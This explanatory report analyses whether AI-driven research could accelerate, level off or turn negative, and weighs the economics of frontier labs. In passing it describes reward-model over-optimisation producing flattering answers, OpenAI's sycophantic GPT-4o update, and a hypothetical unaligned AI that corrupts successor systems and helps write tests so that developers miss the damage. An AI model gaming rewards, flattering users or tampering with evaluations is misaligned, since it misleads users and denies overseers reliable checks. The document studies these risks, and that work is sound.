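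A minimum generation time can therefore rule out a singularity and still allow very rapid progress. If each round lasts a month and raises A by 50%, A grows 130-fold a year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even without lasting acceleration. If automation made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that pace, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human rate.

### What could set a ceiling

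A minimum generation time limits how fast A can rise, and a ceiling limits how far. Ord lists several possible ceilings, some much lower than others:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Intelligence may depend on the matter and energy available. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow.
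- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may also be far below the best possible algorithm for the same amount of computing.
- Training data may contain too little about some subjects, especially skills that people cannot easily put into words.
- The first AI systems to do the research may have flaws that stop progress before any of these limits matter.

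An intelligence explosion could thus end well short of the limits of intelligence, and explosions that start from different systems might end at different levels. Forecasters who assume the final system would be almost perfectly rational overlook this.

Data might set one of the lower ceilings, since examples from human experts may be of little use to systems that outperform those experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can easily supply. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to construct better examples themselves, which would take considerable computing power.

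AI systems might also be worse at using research methods they invent than at using today's methods, which they learned from millions of articles, discussions and code samples written by people. If they invented a method as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, no such material would exist for it.

Forethought expects both problems to cause a one-time slowdown but not to stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer. They then take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, each still shorter than the last. This argument works only if the percentage is the same at every stage. If good examples became harder to construct as systems improved, the delay would grow and could cancel the acceleration. Forethought's best evidence that data is not a hard limit is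 that models trained on their own checked attempts can already learn better solutions than any person has demonstrated.

### Returns close to a ceiling

The power law has no ceiling, but a second term can add one. Ord writes the general form as

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

where g represents damping. It starts close to zero and rises until it equals f at the ceiling. The damping could represent a shrinking supply of possible improvements, or the strain of a system's growing size or complexity. For accelerating growth, he suggests

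dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

with K a large constant. The next table uses the system with q = 2 again, so that f(A) = 0.002A², and sets K to 2,000, which puts the ceiling at a level of 1,000.

| Level | Yearly gain without a ceiling | Yearly gain with a ceiling | Growth rate with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 19.8 | 20% |
| 300 | 180 | 164 | 55% |
| 500 | 500 | 375 | 75% |
| 700 | 980 | 500 | 71% |
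| 900 | 1,620 | 308 | 34% |
| 990 | 1,960 | 39 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |

At first the ceiling makes almost no difference. The growth rate peaks at a level of about 577 and then falls, and the yearly gains start to shrink at about 707. Both changes count as "negative returns" in milder senses of the term. But the gain is positive at every level below 1,000 and zero at 1,000. If A starts below the ceiling, it approaches the ceiling more and more slowly and never crosses it, so capability never declines.

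In discrete steps, the same equation can overshoot the ceiling. With six-month rounds, a system at 700 rises to 950, then to 1,038, and then falls to 955. No system can exceed a physical limit even briefly, so this could happen only if the damping came from something like growing complexity, whose effects appear late. Even then, a developer that had kept the previous version could return to it.

### How far away the ceiling is

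Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much an explosion would achieve before a ceiling slowed it. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the "effective limits" of software. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so it stops accelerating well before software reaches those limits. If r starts at 1.2, their median estimate, and the limits are 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, acceleration stops after one sixth of that distance, when software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for nearly eight orders of magnitude.

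Under their median assumption about duplicated work, each doubling takes 6.5 times as long as the one before when r has fallen to 0.1. At r = 0, further effort brings no improvement.

They estimate the distance by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ calculations to train. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, which suggests that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

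They then consider how much better than human learning an ideal method could be, by multiplying several possible gains:

| Possible gain over human learning | Range |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000× |
| Only material relevant to the job | 3–10× |
| Better-quality material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3–10× |
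| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3–10× |

The largest range comes from a comparison with language models, which developers often train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, if it processes one a second. At the same ratio, it would need about two million times as much data. But the ratio may not apply to brains, and some of the other ranges are close to guesses.

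The low ends multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10 because they found 14 extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice. Adding the two to six orders needed to match people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The effective computing power used to develop AI, which counts better software as well as more chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat the distance as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

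### Years of progress in a single year

Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate the pace of software progress at full automation, which they define as the point at which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From surveys of researchers and simple economic calculations, they estimate that this starting pace would be 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. They then ran many simulations that varied the starting pace, r, the distance to the limits and the duplication of research, while keeping computing power fixed. The table shows how often the simulations produced several years of progress in a short period.

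| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of it, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI, because that would take an efficiency gain of about 30 orders of magnitude.

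Including the time to retrain models hardly changed the results. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%. That version starts earlier, when r is higher and the limits are further away. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett as doubting that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace.

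The most persistent criticism of the forecast is that it looks more precise than its evidence allows. One critic asked why better data should improve learning by at most 300 times, and not 3,000 or 3 million. The critic thought readers would mistake simulations and detailed ranges for evidence about how large an explosion could be. Davidson replied that the model is only a few lines long and that stating the guesses openly lets others change them. But the paper had already warned that its numbers deserve little trust, and he agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the simulated range. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it would show.

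This criticism applies more to the estimate for ten years of progress in one year than to the estimate for three. In 40% of the runs, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, so ten years is impossible whatever the other parameters are. All of the runs leave room for three years. When Davidson raised the upper limit on gains over human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three barely changed. The three-year estimate depends mainly on the starting pace and r, for which there is at least some evidence.

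### What measurements of progress can settle

Ord argues that we cannot tell from measurements over a limited range whether growth is heading for a singularity, unless we already know the form of the growth law. The answer depends on an integral that extends to infinity, and data cover only part of that range. Growth that is slow now could speed up later, and fast growth could slow down.

Suppose an analyst studies the earlier system, in which the speed of improvement is proportional to A log A, when A is 100 and gaining 20 points a year. A 1% rise in A then raises the speed of improvement by about 1.22%, so the analyst reports a q of 1.22. If improvement followed a power law with that exponent, A would become infinite after about 23 years. In the actual system, A reaches about 270,000 by then and remains finite. Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. If A grows by 10% in one month,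 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, the trend looks hyperbolic, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

A measured q above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and a q below 1 is some evidence against it. Ord suggests also tracking whether q is changing, and how far and how fast generation times can fall. He thinks governments might require leading laboratories to report how long their training runs take.

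He expects the process to have four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The change from the second phase to the third would be hard to predict. Suppose that every round doubles A. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. The first 24 rounds take 9.2 years, and data from them would be consistent with a power law with a q of about 1.15 and a singularity at year 10, so the minimum could not be detected from those data. A has grown 17-million-fold by then. After that, it doubles once a month, and it is still finite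 at year 10.

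## Whether more research effort could make AI systems worse

Bottlenecks and ceilings can reduce the return on further research to zero. The return is strictly negative only if a developer that does more research ends up with a less capable system than if it had done less. Researchers have documented several ways that extra people, agents, data or optimisation lead to worse results. Most affect one project or kind of task, and a developer that keeps its old system can usually undo the damage.

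### A growth equation with losses

In Jones's equation, a negative λ means that adding researchers slows progress but doesn't reverse it. With λ = −0.2, for example, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87.

For capability to fall, the equation needs a term for losses. The simplest version subtracts a fixed share of A each year:

dA/dt = kA^q − mA

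where m is the loss rate. Progress stops where gains equal losses, at the level

A* = (k/m)^(1/(1−q))

Suppose q is 0.5, a system starts at 100, research at first adds 20 points a year, and the system loses 10% of its level each year. Then k is 2, and A* is (2/0.1)², or 400.

| Level | Yearly gain from research | Yearly loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
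| 900 | 60 | 90 | −30 |

The system reaches about 194 after ten years and 368 after fifty, and never passes 400. It falls only if it starts above 400 or if the developer cuts research. If λ is 1, halving the computing power used for research halves k and lowers A* to 100. A system at 400 would then lose 40 points a year and gain only 20.

When q is above 1, a system grows only if it is above the threshold A*. With q = 2, the same starting point and a loss rate of 25%, A* is 125. A system at 100 gains 20 points a year and loses 25, so it declines towards zero. A system at 150 gains 45 and loses 37.5, so it grows, and its growth accelerates.

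More research helps in all of these cases. With 50% more research, the threshold drops from 125 to 83, and the system at 100 starts to grow. So with a fixed loss rate, capability could fall because there is too little research, but not because there is too much. Extra research can only do harm if losses grow with the amount of research. Suppose R units of research add 10R points a year and cause 0.25R² points of damage. Progress is fastest at 20 units, when the system gains 100 points a year. Beyond 20, each extra unit slows progress, and beyond 40, capability falls.

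Software has no obvious source of large losses in capability, because a saved model performs the same calculations ten years later. The model's knowledge goes out of date, and code written for one chip may run badly on the next, but more research doesn't make either problem worse.

### Large teams of programmers

The best-known claim that extra effort can backfire comes from Fred Brooks, who managed development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s. Brooks's law, from his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff take up experienced colleagues' time, and larger teams have to communicate more. Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 45 to 190.

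In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in 201 open-source projects hosted on GitHub, with more than 100,000 developers in total. Most GitHub projects are tiny, so they sampled across the full range of team sizes, from 2 people to 1,711. Doubling a team's size reduced its members' average output by 22% to 30% when the researchers held constant how many colleagues each person worked with and how much of one another's code members edited.

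Total output still rises in that case, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.56. If output measured progress, λ would be between about 0.5 and 0.64, well above zero. But Gote and colleagues measured how much code people changed, counting both additions and removals as output. A programmer who breaks a working feature can therefore score as highly as one who repairs it, so their data could not reveal harmful work.

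Other studies of open-source projects disagree on whether output grows faster or slower than the team. One group found that it grew faster in 104 of 164 projects, while another found that it grew more slowly in all 58 of theirs. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, repeated both analyses and traced the disagreement more to measurement methods than to the choice of projects. For example, the first group appears to have averaged only the periods with a statistically significant relationship, which removed results close to zero.

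### Teams of AI agents

AI agents also get in one another's way. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, describes the company's attempts to run many agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent change it at a time. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting. When Cursor removed the lock, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

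Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out assigned tasks. Hundreds could now work together, and in about a week they wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The original slowdown therefore came from how Cursor had organised the agents, not from their number. However, this is the company's own account, and the number of lines does not measure the browser's quality.

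*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%, because its members could study company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third was needed.

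Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the rule has exceptions in their data. On a set of office tasks, one kind of team succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 63% for single agents. Each team also had only a single agent's computing budget, so the experiment tested dividing a fixed amount of effort, not adding more.

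In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), total effort did increase. Between one and eight copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, and then the first copy answered. With larger models, accuracy often rose and then fell as copies were added. For example, one Qwen model answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The discussion was padded to the same length in each case, so longer text alone does not explain the decline.

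Those percentages come from 17 questions asked three times each, and the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51. A Llama model dropped 27 percentage points on logical reasoning between one agent and eight, which is harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and the smallest ones got worse as soon as other agents were added, so adding agents may harm stronger models less.

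Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size from 1 to 32 agents on eight web development tasks. Each agent processed the least text in teams of around eight, but total text use rose with every increase in team size. The per-agent result measures only text use, so it does not show that eight agents build the best software.

These experiments give good evidence that adding agents to a single team can lower its performance on some tasks, especially those in which each step depends on the last. They give much weaker evidence of a negative λ for a whole laboratory, because a developer with 800 agents can run 100 teams of eight. If those teams repeat one another's work, the extra teams add nothing but do no harm. Adding agents also doesn't change the model they run on.

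### Complexity and maintenance

A second possible source of harm is that the software becomes harder to work on as it grows. Brooks estimated that each repair to a large program has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing a new defect. At 50%, removing 100 defects takes 200 repairs on average. More repair work makes the program worse only if each repair introduces more than one defect on average. Brooks expected repairs to gradually destroy a program's structure until further repairs made no net progress.

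Gote and colleagues found that developers produced much less in teams that mostly edited one another's code, which gives some support to the idea that tangled work is slow. AI agents could make this problem worse by writing code faster than anyone can understand it, or reduce it by making large rewrites easier. In another of Cursor's experiments, agents replaced the framework beneath the company's own product, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 in a little over three weeks. The result passed early automated checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review.

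Complexity of this kind could slow every part of AI research, because all of it depends on shared code for training and testing. It would not make an already trained model less capable. Capability would fall only if a developer trained a new model with the broken code and then adopted that model.

### Training on AI-generated data

Bad training data does affect the model itself. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset, and fine-tuned the next copy on that dataset. They repeated this for several generations, and the models got worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

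One cause is that rare material disappears by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers some obscure subject, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the subject, in which case the next model cannot learn it. Errors in what each model learns add to the loss.

In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation's training set, and performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each new dataset to it. They proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error then never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value. If each dataset instead replaces the last, the error after ten generations is ten times its first-generation value.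 Their tests on models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that a small fixed share of low-quality synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even when the rest of the data is real. Returns to more data then fall to zero but do not turn negative.

Of the mechanisms discussed here, model collapse most clearly lowers overall capability. Models get worse first on rare subjects, then on ordinary text. But this happens only if a developer discards real data and trains on its models' unfiltered output. Laboratories more often keep only the synthetic examples that pass an automatic check, and the check adds information the model did not have.

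### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Its predictions are imperfect, so a language model can learn to earn high scores without giving better answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers can push this process before answers get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score highly on one of them. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

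One of their methods was to generate n answers and choose the one that the imitation scored highest. They found that the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, a is the initial benefit, and b is how quickly the benefit wears off. More precisely, d is the square root of ln n − (n−1)/n. The score peaks when d is a/(2b) and returns to its starting value when d is a/b.

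With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best choice is to generate about 150 answers, which gives a gold score of 1. Generating 22,000 answers lowers the score to 0.75, and generating 24 million brings it back to zero. The score falls because the extra computing power turns up answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest score any of them gave. This almost eliminated the decline when the models were used to choose among many answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that these ensembles still fail when all their reward models make the same mistake.

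Over-optimising a reward worsens the qualities that the reward measures badly. A model might become more flattering or long-winded without getting worse at mathematics. Over-optimisation could lower overall capability if most of the model's training used that reward, but a developer with an independent test can see when performance peaks and stop training there.

### Tasks on which larger models or longer reasoning do worse

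AI models do worse on some tasks as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 such tasks, collected through a public contest. One task was to treat π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, because they had learned the usual value more thoroughly.

Many of these failures turned out to be temporary. Wei and colleagues, in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models.

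Longer reasoning can cause similar failures. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one, models had to count a person's fruits, given an apple, an orange and an irrelevant statement about the probability that the apple is of a certain variety. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to be distracted by such details. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some gave too much weight to weak predictors instead of hours of study, but worked examples largely corrected this.

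*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) reports that models make less consistent mistakes the longer they reason and act. Mistakes can become less consistent without becoming more frequent, and a developer can reduce random errors by combining several attempts.

These results all concern particular tasks, many of which the researchers designed or selected because models failed at them. The same larger models improved on most other tests. Longer reasoning is also a way to use a finished model rather than research on the next one, and a developer can limit it where it does harm.

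### Discarding a worse successor

The main reply to all of these mechanisms is that nobody has to adopt a worse system. If a laboratory trains a less capable successor, it can delete it and keep using the old model. The laboratory has wasted time and money, but its capability has not fallen, so the marginal return on the failed research is zero.

An episode at OpenAI shows how this works in practice and where it can go wrong. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, automated tests and trials with users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. One likely cause was an additional reward based on users' ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept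 flattery in check. OpenAI had kept the previous version and began restoring it three days after the release.

### When discarding fails

A developer using a noisy test can miss a decline. Suppose every candidate successor is either one point better or one point worse than the current system, and the developer adopts it if it scores higher on the test. If the measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the developer adopts 69% of the better candidates and 31% of the worse ones. Whether capability rises depends on how common the better ones are.

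| Share of candidates that are better | Average change per candidate | Average change with a test 16 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| 30% | −0.01 | +0.28 |
| 10% | −0.21 | +0.08 |

In the bottom row, more research makes the system worse under the ordinary test. A laboratory loses about four points on average if it tries 20 candidates and about eight if it tries 40. The same test works well when half of all candidates are improvements, so a test that worked for years could start to make systems worse as good ideas became rarer.

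A larger test fixes the problem, because 16 times as many questions cut the random error to a quarter. Comparing the current system with a much older version also helps, because small losses add up until even a noisy test can detect them. Neither remedy works if the test leaves out the ability that is declining. If a laboratory tests only coding and mathematics, for example, its systems could gradually lose research judgement without any change in their scores.

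Keeping the old model may not be enough either. Its knowledge becomes dated, so the developer eventually has to train on newer text, a larger share of which AI systems will have written. The developer can't reverse that change to the web by storing its own old models and datasets.

A decline would be hardest to reverse if the AI doing the research caused it on purpose. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement could allow a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, to corrupt every later system. If that AI also helped write the tests, the developers might not know that anything was wrong, or which stored version was the last sound one.

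## When further capability costs more than it is worth

The net return, which is the value of a gain in capability minus its cost, can be negative even while A keeps rising. A laboratory can keep A from falling by deleting any model worse than the last one, but it cannot recover the money it spent on a better model that earns less than it cost. The sign of the net return depends on how fast the cost of progress grows compared with its value, and on whose costs and benefits one counts.

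### The cost of successive doublings

With λ = 1, Jones's research equation is dA/dt = δRA^(1−β). The effort needed for a small gain dA is then

A^(β−1) dA/δ

Adding up these amounts from A to 2A gives the effort needed for one doubling:

A^β(2^β − 1)/(βδ)

The next doubling starts from 2A instead of A, so it takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the last if β is 0.5, twice as much if β is 1, and 8 times as much if β is 3. Suppose the first doubling costs $1 billion and the price of research effort never changes. The fifth costs $4 billion if β is 0.5, and about $4 trillion if β is 3.

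With full automation, each doubling of efficiency halves the cost of a unit of research effort, because the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then costs 2^(β−1) times as much as the one before, which is 0.7 times as much at β = 0.5, the same at β = 1, and 4 times as much at β = 3. With λ = 1, progress accelerates only when β is below 1, so whenever progress accelerates, each doubling also costs less than the last.

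### Where a profit-seeking developer would stop

A developer that cares only about profit should stop when the next doubling would cost more than it is worth. Where that happens depends on what successive doublings are worth, and there are at least three plausible assumptions:

- Each doubling is worth half as much as the last, as when a product already does nearly everything its customers want.
- Every doubling is worth the same.
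- Each doubling is worth twice as much as the last, as when a developer can sell twice as much AI labour at an unchanged price.

The table shows how many doublings are worth paying for if the first costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion. The numbers in brackets apply when AI does all the research.

| Value of each doubling relative to the last | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 (7) | 2 (4) | 1 (2) |
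| The same | 7 (no limit) | 4 (no limit) | 2 (2) |
| Twice | no limit (no limit) | no limit (no limit) | 2 (4) |

If β is 3 and every doubling is worth the same, the third doubling would cost $64 billion with human researchers. The developer would have a system twice as good, but at a net loss of $54 billion.

Acceleration does not guarantee profit. At β = 0.5, a fully automated loop accelerates, but if each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the eighth doubling costs more than it brings in. A developer can also profit while progress slows, as in the first four doublings in the bottom right of the table. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to economic output, and they ask laboratories for data on how such gains affect the laboratories' access to finance.

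### Why competitors may spend more

Competition can make a doubling worth buying even when it would otherwise lose money. Suppose two rival laboratories can each pay $64 billion for a doubling that would bring in $10 billion of new sales. If only one buys it, that laboratory also takes $60 billion of business from the other.

| | Rival does not buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory does not buy | $0 | −$60 billion |
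| Laboratory buys | +$6 billion | −$54 billion |

Each laboratory does better by buying, whatever its rival does. But if both buy, neither gains any business from the other and each loses $54 billion.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the speed of research. Each laboratory in its model chooses how much of its computing power to use for research, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prize for all of them, so each one ignores part of the risk it creates. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they agreed on the research share that was jointly best, they would take 69 months, with a probability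 of about 4%.

The racing figures are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan then set the strength of the contest to make the model's laboratories race at that pace, the model cannot show that real laboratories do. It does show how much the contest would have to matter for laboratories to race that fast. At that pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience for the prize and indifference to rivals' share of the risk would lead a laboratory to give up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest.

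In the model, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Anthropic seems to see its own position similarly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus for the company's share offering to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which it calls "closing the loop".

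### Revenue that pays for more research

Capability also brings in revenue, which a developer can spend on more chips, data and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can operate within one company, whose sales fund its next model, or across a whole economy, where higher output funds more investment.

In this model, progress accelerates if the combined strength of three channels is greater than 1. The first is the research loop described so far, in which better AI finds better algorithms. In the second, revenue buys computing power and data for training. In the third, revenue buys computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers.

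Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6, a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and the developer then expands its computing power and data by 0.5% as well. If 1% more of both raises capability by 0.5%, this second channel adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the third channel adds 0.2, the total is 1.05. Because this is above 1, progress accelerates, even though no channel could sustain acceleration by itself.

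The loop does not necessarily make an unprofitable doubling profitable. A developer with more revenue can afford to lose $54 billion on one, but it still loses the money. Growth helps if it also raises the value of an improvement. For example, halving the cost of running a model saves a company ten times as much once it has ten times as many customers.

### Innovation networks

The condition comes from a more general model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), which represents the economy as an innovation network, where progress in each sector can depend on technology in the others. For instance, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research.

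Growth is explosive if feedback across the whole network is strong enough, even when it is too weak within every sector. The test uses a matrix of how much a 1% rise in each technology speeds up progress in itself and in every other technology. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which plays the same role as the exponent q in a one-sector model, is above 1.

With two sectors, software (S) and hardware (H), the equations could be

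dS/dt = k₁S^a H^b

dH/dt = k₂S^c H^d

The exponents a and d describe how each technology affects its own progress, and b and c are the links between them. If a and d are both below 1, neither sector can accelerate alone. Together they accelerate if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Suppose a and d are both 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.25. If b and c are both 0.6, their product is 0.36 and growth accelerates. If better chips help software research but better software doesn't help improve chips, c is zero and growth slows, however large b is.

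Weak links between sectors are enough to make growth accelerate when one sector is already close to the threshold. Suppose a is 0.98, d is 0.5, and AI does 5% of chip research, so that 1% better software speeds up chip research by 0.05%. If 1% better chips speed up software research by 0.3%, the product of the links is 0.015, which exceeds the required 0.01, so growth accelerates. If a were 0.8, the requirement would be 0.1 and the same links would be far too weak.

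In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. A result like this depends on strong returns in software, because so little automation elsewhere cannot contribute much. It also depends on the feedback between technology and research staying strong as technology improves, and on each cycle of that feedback getting faster without limit.

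Critics of explosive growth models dispute all three requirements. Their objections are the same as those to a single research loop: returns to software research are uncertain, computing power is a bottleneck, and each generation of chips takes time to build.

Reinvestment is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their version that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to economic output, but AI has so far added little measurable output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops through the wider economy to be slower than the research loop. A single company's loop can be much stronger, since its revenue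 can multiply in a year while the economy barely changes.

### What a leading developer spends and earns

The most detailed public evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. It showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion over half a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss is weak evidence of whether building AI is profitable, because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). The notes rose in value because the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

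The operating figures are more informative. US rules require annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not half-year figures, so it is safest to treat the latter as unaudited.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 |
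| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, between April and June 2026. So far, its revenue has grown faster than its costs, as one would expect if successive gains in capability have been worth at least what they cost.

But these figures are averages, and the decision to stop depends on the return from the next improvement. The computing bill covers both training new models and running existing ones for customers. A company could make a large profit from its current models and still lose money on the next improvement. Revenue depends on how many people have heard of a product and how well rivals are doing, as well as on capability.

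The filing also describes commitments to spend much more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts them at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts those for computing alone at roughly $800 billion. At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic would need nine and a half years of revenue to cover the lower figure and about 17 to cover the higher one. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

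AI laboratories fund most of their spending with money from investors who expect future returns, rather than from current revenue, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Spending can therefore continue for years after returns turn negative, or stop while returns are still positive if investors lose confidence. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, and that doubts about how soon AI spending will pay off had caused a wider fall in technology shares.

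In the estimate that Tadepalli weights most heavily, the price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance falls about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $31 next year and about $10 the year after. This makes AI worth using for more jobs, but it also gives a developer little time to charge a high price for a new ability before cheaper models can match it.

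### When society should stop

A developer's profit can be smaller or larger than the value of its work to society. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth much more to their users than the companies earn from them. But a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

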